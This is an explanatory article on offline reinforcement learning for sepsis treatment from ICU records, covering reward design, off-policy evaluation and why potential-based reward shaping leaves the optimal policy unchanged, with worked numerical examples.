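# Potential-based reward shaping in offline reinforcement learning for clinical treatment, and what goes wrong when the shaping is misspecified

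## How treatment policies are learned from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning is a way to learn how to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of past records, without trying anything out. Researchers apply it to intensive care records, hoping to find treatment rules that would save more patients than current practice does. It requires a reward, a number that scores each step of treatment, but survival, the outcome that matters most, is known only at the end. Many researchers therefore add intermediate rewards based on physiological measurements, which is called reward shaping. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step, where Φ is a number for how promising the patient's condition looks and γ is a discount factor. It is the only general form that provably leaves the best treatment rule unchanged. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues pointed out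 in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that some early rewards for sepsis lack this form. A shaping term without it can make a worse treatment score higher than a better one.

Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure falls, and clinicians raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which make up for low blood volume, and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional order as giving fluids until they bring no further improvement, then starting vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and clinicians still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments. A fluid dose that looks good at first may still do harm, because excess fluid can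 collect in the tissues and damage organs days later.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe this problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in a *state* s, which is the information available to the model about the patient at that moment, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* a is the treatment over the next few hours. The patient then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This Markov assumption is demanding because the state has to include everything in the patient's history that is relevant to what happens next. The *reward* r is a number assigned to the step. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers estimate the clinicians' own unwritten policy, called the behaviour policy, from the doses in the records.

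Two measurements in the state are especially important for shaped rewards. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, giving a total from 0 to 24. A higher score means worse organ function and, as *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes, a higher risk of death. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, among other causes, and clinicians treat a high or rising level as a warning. Both measure the patient's condition, not the outcome people ultimately care about.

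The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stay, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. Suppose a stay has 18 steps and a reward of +100 for survival arrives on the last. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 84.3 at the first step. With γ = 0.7, which *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses in its sepsis experiment to emphasise short-term effects of treatment, it is worth only 0.23. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas's *ICU-Sepsis*, a simulated sepsis ward for testing algorithms, uses γ = 1 and gives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the expected return is the probability of surviving.

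The *Q-value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following policy π from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γQ^π(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π.

Suppose a dose leads with equal probability to a state worth 90 or to a state worth −20, and the step itself carries no reward. With γ = 0.99 the Q-value of the dose is 0.99 × 35, or about 34.7. For the best possible policy the equation takes the highest-valued action at the next state instead of an average over the policy's actions:

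Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over a′.

Q-learning uses this second equation to estimate Q-values. It starts from arbitrary guesses and, for each recorded step, moves the guess for Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). These updates spread a reward at the end of a stay back to earlier decisions. The learned policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

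### From a hospital stay to a trajectory

The records come mostly from a few databases. MIMIC-III covers more than forty thousand intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and some newer studies, such as *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025), use its successor, MIMIC-IV. The eICU databases hold records from many American hospitals that use a Philips remote monitoring service. AmsterdamUMCdb holds Dutch records, which *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* used for another sepsis treatment, steroids. All of these databases are messy. In the eICU data, for example, one team found over 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine.

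Researchers divide a hospital stay into equal time steps to turn it into a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The usual sepsis set-up, as restated in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, in four-hour steps, which gives at most 18 decisions. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) use a slightly longer window and compare steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They collect 38 features per step, and a recurrent neural network condenses the history so far into a state of 128 numbers. The action is the treatment given in the next step, so a decision never depends on measurements taken after it. They sort fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.

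| Level | Fluids, one-hour step (mL) | Fluids, four-hour step (mL) | Vasopressor (μg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | under 125 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 125 to 250 | 500 to 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 3 | 250 to 500 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 500 or more | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

Suppose a patient receives 750 mL of fluid over four hours, with a vasopressor at 0.1 μg/kg/min throughout. In four-hour steps, the fluid and the vasopressor are both recorded as level 2. The record is the same whether the fluid ran in evenly or all went in during the first hour, which clinicians would regard as different treatments. Hourly steps would show fluid at level 2 four times in the first case, and at level 4 followed by three zeros in the second.

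The learned policy can be very sensitive to how researchers define the patient's state. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

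The simplest reward is zero at every step except the last, where it depends on the patient's outcome. Researchers must still choose when to measure survival. Sun and Tang gave a reward of +100 if the patient was alive at discharge or at the end of the trajectory, and 5.9% of their patients died. Gottesman and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days, and their mortality was 21%. Both cohorts come from MIMIC-III, but the two teams also selected patients differently, so the end point is not the only reason for the gap.

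### Doses that nobody tried

The central difficulty of offline learning is that an algorithm trained on hospital records cannot test its estimates by trying treatments. If an algorithm trained in a simulator overrates a dose, it will try that dose, get a poor result and lower its estimate.

Suppose that in some state clinicians used only two of the 25 actions, and the values estimated from the data are 20 and 35. A neural network still estimates a value for each of the other 23. If one of those estimates happens to be 80, the Q-learning update uses it as the maximum and raises the value of the previous state, even though no clinician gave that dose in this state. The next update carries the error back another step. This can happen even if the estimates are not too high on average, because taking the maximum tends to select overestimates.

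*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it can be. In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, two agents trained on identical data that one of them had collected, and the other did markedly worse in every trial. In another, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour drifted away from the expert's actions while its value estimates diverged. Gottesman and colleagues saw what looks like the same problem in their learned sepsis policies, which tended to give minimal treatment to patients with very high SOFA scores. Such patients usually receive aggressive treatment and often die anyway. The records contain almost nobody that ill who went untreated, so there was no evidence in the data against a high value estimate for minimal treatment.

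The remedies are called pessimistic because they all discourage actions that the data cover poorly. Three algorithms recur in the clinical literature.

- **Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** restricts the choice of action. In the version for discrete actions by Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a model estimates how often the behaviour policy takes each action, and the algorithm considers only actions whose probability, relative to the most common one, exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0 gives back ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation of the clinicians.
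- **Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every action available but lowers the estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that pushes down the Q-values of actions the learner currently favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. With a large enough penalty weight α, they prove that the estimated value of a policy does not exceed its true value, with high probability.
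- **Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with an upper expectile, a kind of lopsided average that leans towards the better actions in the data. The policy then comes from imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than expected.

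All of these methods give up some possible improvement to rely less on guesswork, and how much to give up is a judgement. Researchers are still experimenting with when to make this trade-off. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) makes it when the system selects a treatment, instead of during training. A cruder option is to delete rare actions before learning starts. Choudhary and colleagues drop any action that occurs 20 times or fewer in a state. In their simulator, choosing at random then gives the same 78% survival as the estimated clinicians' policy, while the best policy reaches 88%. Removing the rare doses makes it hard to choose a very bad treatment, but it also leaves fewer chances to discover a better one.

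### Scoring a policy without using it

It would be irresponsible to try an unproven policy on patients just to see how it performs, so researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate its value from existing records. Clinical studies mostly use two methods, which fail in different ways.

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. The ratio for each step is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The product of these ratios over the stay is the patient's weight w, and the estimate of the new policy's value is the weighted average of the returns G, ΣwG / Σw. As an example, two invented patients with two decisions each start in the same state and receive different doses. One of them survives, and γ is 1.

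| | Step 1 ratio | Step 2 ratio | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 2.4 | +100 |
| Patient B | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.6 | −100 |

The estimate is (2.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100) / 3.0 = 60, or 80% survival on this scale. The plain average of the records is 0, or 50% survival. The new policy looks better because it favours the first dose that patient A received.

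If the new policy always gives patient A's first dose, patient B's weight falls to zero and the estimate rises to 100, a perfect score based on one patient. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², shows this by falling from about 1.5 in the table to exactly 1.

Real hospital stays have many more steps, and the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 2 at each of 18 steps gives a weight of 262,144. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports an effective sample size of a few dozen for a sepsis policy on a cohort of 3,855 patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a stroke study, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients in one of its analyses, or 0.21%. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%.

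Shorter time steps reduce the effective sample size further because they increase the number of decisions per patient. In Sun and Tang's comparison, a policy trained and tested on four-hour steps had an effective sample size of 162, and one using one-hour steps had 48. The hourly policy scored 95.8 and the clinicians 94.1, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the policy's 95% confidence interval, 93.5 to 97.9, includes the clinicians' score.

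*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), does not use importance weights. It fits a Q-function for the new policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to the recorded steps, using the actions the new policy would take next. The estimate of the policy's value is the average Q-value at the start of the hospital stays. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) prefers FQE when the learned policy differs greatly from the clinicians' behaviour, because the estimate is more stable in that case.

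FQE's estimates can be stable but inaccurate. When the new policy picks doses that the records lack, FQE has to extrapolate their values. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested FQE on 32 benchmark tasks where the true returns were available. Across 20 policies per task, the correlation between FQE's estimates and the true returns averaged 0.01. A penalty on overestimation raised it to 0.37. These were not hospital tasks, and the policies all came from one algorithm, so the figures may not carry over to clinical data. Still, an FQE estimate seems to deserve much less trust than narrow error bars would suggest.

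### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, which became a model for later work on sepsis. The team built it from MIMIC-III and tested it on the Philips records. It used four-hour steps, about 750 clusters of patients as states, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The Philips records lacked 90-day outcomes, so the team used death in hospital instead. The median value of the learned policy, estimated by weighted importance sampling (WIS), was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the patients had received.

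One group of critics soon reported that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians under WIS. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that WIS evaluates such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. This explanation is fair, but it raises a problem for the method, because the weights are supposed to correct for differences in severity. A high score for giving no drugs suggests either that the states miss something clinicians could see or that too few matching patients remain. They also said that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

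They also defended their choice to reward what matters to patients rather than short-term improvements in blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation, which trials had shown can be followed by worse survival. This choice made the reward zero at every step but the last.

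## Why a treatment reward is hard to write and hard to test

Rewarding only survival, as the AI Clinician did, is the most direct way to state the goal of treatment. Riachi and colleagues also consider it less prone to mistakes than a reward built from organ failure scores. Researchers add to it mainly because one outcome at the end of a stay gives an algorithm little to learn from, and because survival leaves out much of what patients want. An addition made for either reason can go wrong, and a team with only old records will struggle to notice.

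### One outcome per patient

A patient with 18 treatment decisions has only one outcome. If the patient survives, the final reward does not show which decisions helped, which made no difference and which did harm that the patient survived. To solve this *credit assignment problem*, an algorithm has to compare many patients who were in similar states and received different doses, and the effect of a dose is usually small compared with the variation between patients. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, γ is 1, and 20% of patients die. The average return is then 60, with a standard deviation of 80 between patients, and cutting mortality to 19% would raise the average by only 2.

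The standard sample-size formula for clinical trials gives an idea of how much data such a difference requires. Suppose mortality is p₁ in one randomised group and p₂ in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% false positive rate, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. For a fall from 20% to 19%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1539) / 0.0001, or about 25,000 patients per arm. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

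| Fall in mortality | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 900 |
| 20% to 16% | 1,400 |
| 20% to 19% | 24,600 |
| 20% to 19.75% | 400,000 |

Trials usually aim for effects near the top of this table. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* found that trials typically assumed a 5-percentage-point fall in mortality, while the clinicians it surveyed typically put the largest plausible fall at 4.5 points. The effect of a single decision might be closer to the last row. If a better policy cut mortality by 4.5 points, and 18 decisions contributed equally, each would account for 0.25 points.

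Even the largest trials fall short of the third row. Mega-ROX, a trial of oxygen targets, has reached 40,000 participants, and the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ) calls it the world's largest intensive care study. Its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR) lists an assumed control mortality of 29.7%. By the formula above, the trial would have 80% power to detect a fall in mortality of about 1.3 percentage points.

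*medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) trained treatment policies on a cohort of 7,501 sepsis patients, with 25 possible actions at each step. A trial that randomised those patients to two treatments could have detected a fall in the outcome rate from 20% to about 17.5%. But clinicians chose the treatments, and 25 actions over 18 steps allow about 10²⁵ different sequences.

This comparison somewhat understates what reinforcement learning can do. An algorithm can learn something useful without a statistically significant result, and the Bellman equation lets it pool information from patients who pass through the same state. But it still has only 7,501 outcomes to learn from.

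More frequent measurements are therefore very tempting, both to people writing rewards and to people designing trials. *Protocol for a Randomized Controlled Trial to Evaluate a Permissive Blood Pressure Target* describes a trial in children whose outcome combines deaths with days on a ventilator. The trial needs 1,900 patients for 90% power to detect a fall in mortality from 13% to 11% together with 18 fewer hours of ventilation. For the fall in mortality alone, the sample-size formula gives about 11,000. The trial can be smaller because its designers accept less time on a ventilator as one of its goals.

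*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) sorts healthcare rewards into sparse rewards such as mortality, surrogates such as the time until a patient comes off the ventilator, and imitative rewards that score agreement with physicians. Surrogates can give earlier feedback but may not track the outcome that matters. Because imitative rewards score agreement at every step, they also reward agreement with physicians' mistakes.

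### Putting a price on other outcomes

According to *Delta inflation*, mortality became the standard outcome in critical care trials because it avoids arguments about clinical relevance and about whether researchers recorded the outcome fairly. But it also misses real benefits. In the SOHO trial, high-flow oxygen did not improve survival but significantly reduced the need for a breathing tube (Baranwal, 2026, *High-Flow Oxygen Reduces Intubation but Not Mortality in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*). A reward based only on survival would treat high-flow oxygen and the oxygen therapy it was compared with as equally good, even though most patients would prefer the one less likely to lead to a breathing tube.

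How well patients function later also matters. The LOGICAL trial of oxygen therapy after cardiac arrest, described in *Oxygen targets don't change outcomes after cardiac arrest* (Chapman, 2026), measured survival with a favourable functional outcome at 180 days. That endpoint is closer to what most people would want from treatment, but even further from the decisions made in the intensive care unit (ICU).

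Adding these outcomes to a reward means deciding how much each is worth. Suppose the reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, minus 2 for every day on a ventilator. Raising the risk of death by one percentage point also lowers the expected reward by 2, so the reward treats an extra day of ventilation as equal to that added risk. This trade-off may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about patients' lives that the records cannot confirm. Any other choice of weights would also imply a trade-off.

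The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* has a real example. Its standard reward uses the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death:

r = −mRS/6 − 0.3 (if the patient died) + 0.1 (if mRS is 0 or 1)

The formula scores death at −1.30, severe disability (grade 5) at −0.83 and slight disability (grade 2) at −0.33. Saving one patient from death but leaving them severely disabled therefore raises the score by 0.47. Improving another patient from severe to slight disability raises it by 0.50, so the formula ranks the second slightly higher. Some people would agree with this ranking and others would strongly object. The study describes the formula as typical practice in clinical reinforcement learning.

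Plausible additions to the reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a reward for shorter stays can favour premature discharge. Leaving out the burden of treatment risks what Xu and colleagues call a "Pyrrhic victory", a policy that pursues survival through very aggressive intervention. Zhao also argues against writing firm clinical prohibitions as large negative rewards, because an algorithm can violate them if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

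Researchers have not agreed on a set of weights. *Position* (2024), by Luo, Pan, Watkinson and Zhu, notes that several sepsis studies put clinical risk scores in the reward but weighted the components differently. Zhao recommends making sensitivity to such choices a primary analysis. If small changes in the weights lead to very different policies, the reward specification has a problem that picking the highest-scoring policy would not solve.

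### Deaths in intensive care or within 90 days

Even a reward based only on survival requires choosing when to stop counting deaths. Xu and colleagues count only deaths before ICU discharge in their survival-reward baseline, because they think an algorithm should be judged only on outcomes within its control. An algorithm penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a bad idea. Later deaths may also have little to do with the doses given in the first three days.

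The case for using 90-day mortality is that some patients leave intensive care alive but die later. In UK-ROX, a British trial of oxygen targets for adults on ventilators, mortality was about 29% at ICU discharge and about 40% at one year, according to CHEST Physician's *No benefit found for conservative oxygen therapy*. The 90-day figure was about 35%. An ICU endpoint would count patients who died after leaving intensive care as successes. This is a particular problem for fluids, whose harm can be delayed. UK-ROX itself used 90-day mortality, and its designers planned for 16,500 patients to detect a fall of 2.5 percentage points in it, according to Critical Care Reviews' *UK ROX*.

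The extra noise in 90-day mortality seems like a fairly weak objection to using it. When mortality rises from 29% to 35%, the variance p(1 − p) rises by about 10%, so a study would need about 10% more patients if the treatment saves the same number of lives by both dates. If it saves fewer by 90 days, some of the patients it kept alive in intensive care died soon afterwards, and a good reward should account for that. Xu and colleagues' concern about discharge also matters less in their sepsis task, because the algorithm chooses only fluids and vasopressors and cannot keep anyone in the unit. The 90-day endpoint looks better wherever the records follow patients that long, but the Philips records do not.

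### Nobody watches the policy run

Most people who design rewards for games or robots get them wrong at first and fix them after watching how the agent behaves. Riachi and colleagues describe a well-known case from a racing game that rewarded the agent for collecting points from targets along the track. The trained agent went round in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. Anyone watching could see the problem immediately and change the reward.

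If an algorithm decides which tests to order and loses reward for bad results, it could score well by not ordering the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection. In a simulator, the designer could look up the hidden infection and see the simulated patient deteriorate. With hospital records, the designer gets a list of recommendations and an estimate of their value. If the estimate uses the same faulty reward, skipping the tests raises it, but so would a real improvement in care or an overestimate for a dose that doesn't appear in the records.

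Scoring the policy on survival instead avoids some of this circularity, but it brings back the sparse outcomes that led researchers to add rewards. The effective sample size also tends to be smallest for the policies that depart furthest from what clinicians did, which are the ones that most need checking.

Another option is to build a simulator from the records and run the policy there. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a simulated patient, does this. It notes that simulation avoids the high variance of importance sampling but depends on the accuracy of the model, and that agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either alone. Agreement helps, but both methods use the same records and can share the same mistakes. Riachi and colleagues cite experiments by Oberst and Sontag in which a model learned from data with hidden confounders wrongly predicted that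 patients would be discharged under the new policy. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) asks clinicians to examine surprisingly good predictions like these as one of several warning signs.

### Is the reward the main bottleneck?

*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward engineering is "the bottleneck" for applying reinforcement learning to clinical time series. Games come with a natural reward, such as winning, but in healthcare someone has to design, validate and interpret the reward. The position paper draws practical guidelines from case studies and calls for a research culture in which people benchmark and publish reward designs and get credit for them as contributions.

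Reward design deserves more attention than it gets, but the claim that it is *the* bottleneck is harder to defend. Even with a perfect reward, the records would still reflect clinicians' reasons for choosing each treatment, and many of those reasons are missing from the data. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the example of clinicians who stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care. In the records, this can look like an ordinary dose reduction. Sepsis studies usually try to exclude palliative patients, but they can exclude only those whom the records identify.

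*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* suggests that the problem is widespread. Randomisation makes the patients in different arms of a trial similar on average. Researchers try to recreate this in records by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their condition. In held-out records from the sepsis data, basic weighting made the treatment groups more alike for only the first two steps with 25 actions, and for the first four with fluid doses alone. This could mean that important information is missing, that the model of clinicians' choices is wrong, or that the check is too noisy over a long stay. Any of these would be a problem for a method that relies on 18-step comparisons.

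Policy evaluation may also be a serious source of error. Across about 450 training runs in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the values that learning algorithms computed for their own policies were 5 to 131 times higher than separate estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Luo and colleagues also call for more careful policy evaluation. These problems overlap, since information about a patient's prognosis can leak into the reward and make a treatment look better or worse than it is.

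The inability to test policies seems the most fundamental of these problems. If researchers could reliably measure what a policy does to patients, they could find most bad rewards by trial and error, as game designers do, though they would still have to argue about the value of a day on a ventilator. A perfect reward would help much less with confounding or evaluation. The benchmarks that Basu and colleagues propose face the same difficulty, because ranking reward designs by the care they produce requires a reliable way to score the resulting policies.

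## How potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

A team that cannot observe its policy in use needs some assurance, before training starts, that an added reward will not change which treatment is best. Potential-based shaping provides this assurance for one form of added reward, even when the values in the shaping term are badly wrong. The result dates from 1999 and was partly motivated by earlier work on a simulated bicycle.

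### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The goal was a kilometre away, too far to reach by chance, so they rewarded the agent for riding towards it but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none of it on the rest.

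In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a line of states that has the goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back between two neighbouring states. Without discounting, it can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

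Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this. The round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything. In effect, the designer has assigned the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the states along the line, and adds the change in that number to the agent's reward at each step.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward is safe in this sense. Take a Markov decision process with transition probabilities T, discount factor γ and base reward R, and train the learner on R + F, where F(s, a, s′) is the shaping term. F is *potential-based* if some function Φ of the state satisfies, for every s, a and s′,

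F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R, and vice versa. This holds for any Φ, any T and any R.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are some T and some R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

*Robusta* (2021), which applies the theorem to selecting input variables, restates both halves along with a technical condition. If γ is below 1, the equation for F must hold in every state. If γ = 1, the process must have a final state that every policy eventually reaches, and the equation need not hold in that state. In episodes such as hospital stays, Φ must also be zero at the end, a condition that is easy to break in practice.

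The necessity half still allows a shaping term without the potential form to be harmless in a particular hospital, but nobody can guarantee this without knowing something about T and R. Suppose two treatments lead to the same next state, and a shaping term adds 1 more to the reward for the first than for the second. The shaping reverses the choice if the base reward favours the second treatment by 0.5, but changes nothing if the base reward favours it by 2. Ng and colleagues make the same qualification in their abstract, where they write that other transformations may fail "unless further assumptions are made". Researchers who work from hospital records can write down R but do not know T, so this warning fully applies to them.

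The theorem concerns rewards added to R. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that do so.

### Why the shaping cancels

One proof of sufficiency adds up the shaping terms over a stay. Suppose a patient passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, where the record ends. The discounted shaping terms come to

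[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, and the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third. This is a telescoping sum, and over T steps it leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if Φ is zero when the record ends. In a process that never ends, that term approaches zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

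The remainder, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the patient's state before the first decision, which no treatment can change. Every policy therefore loses the same amount from a given starting state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that this preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

The same sum explains why the bicycle would have no reason to circle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, corrects a common misstatement by explaining that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but that the discounted total of these rewards over the whole episode is the same whether or not the agent loops.

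The other proof works on the Q-values and shows what happens inside a single state. Start from the Bellman equation for the best policy, Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ], and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

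Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so the shaped Q-value must be Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. A dose that was 4 points better than another is still 4 points better. Klassen points out that the identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a policy that is close to optimal under the shaped reward is equally close under the base reward. This matters because nobody expects to find the exact optimum from a few thousand hospital stays.

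Both proofs need the γ in the shaping term to match the learner's own discount factor. If they differ, the terms no longer cancel.

### Treat or mask

An invented example shows how wrong Φ can be while the theorem still holds. A patient is in the state Unstable, and there are two options. "Treat" deals with the cause and leads to the state Stable, where the expected outcome is 10. "Mask" improves the measurements but doesn't treat the cause, as when a drug raises blood pressure while an infection spreads. It leads to the state Masked, where the patient looks very well but the expected outcome is 5. The outcome arrives one step later, when the record ends, and γ is 0.9.

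The designer bases Φ on the monitor readings, setting it to 0 for Unstable, 3 for Stable, 9 for Masked and 0 at the end. These values are a badly wrong guide to prognosis because they rank Masked far above Stable. The table gives the value of each option in the Unstable state under four rewards.

| Reward | Treat | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Potential-based shaping | 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9 | 8.1 + 0.9 × (5 − 9) = 4.5 |
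| Φ as a plain bonus on arrival | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 | 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5 |
| Shaping for improvements only | 2.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.7 | 8.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.6 |

With potential-based shaping, masking first gives a reward of 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. On the next step the patient leaves Masked and the shaping subtracts 9, which turns the outcome of 5 into −4. The two shaping terms cancel in the discounted return, which stays at 4.5. This holds for any potential x that the designer gives to Masked, since 0.9x + 0.9(5 − x) is always 4.5.

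A plain bonus adds Φ when the patient reaches a state and never subtracts it later. With this bonus, masking scores 13.5 and treating scores 12, so the learner chooses masking, the worse treatment. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the plain bonus with potential-based shaping for robot locomotion and calls the plain bonus direct reward shaping.

In the last row, the learner receives a reward when Φ rises but no penalty when it falls, which is the mistake in the bicycle reward. A designer might naturally reward clinical improvement but hesitate to penalize a decline that the treatment may not have caused. Leaving out the penalty makes masking look better here, 12.6 to 11.7.

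Plain bonuses do not always change the decision. If the designer had set Masked at 7 instead of 9, masking would score 11.5 and treating would still score higher. The break-even point is 7.5, because the true gap between the treatments is 4.5 and Stable earns a bonus of 3. But the designer can't tell that 7 is safe and 9 is not without knowing how much worse masking is, which the algorithm was supposed to learn.

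### The potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and starting each Q-value at Φ(s). This equivalence also helps explain why a bad Φ does so little lasting damage.

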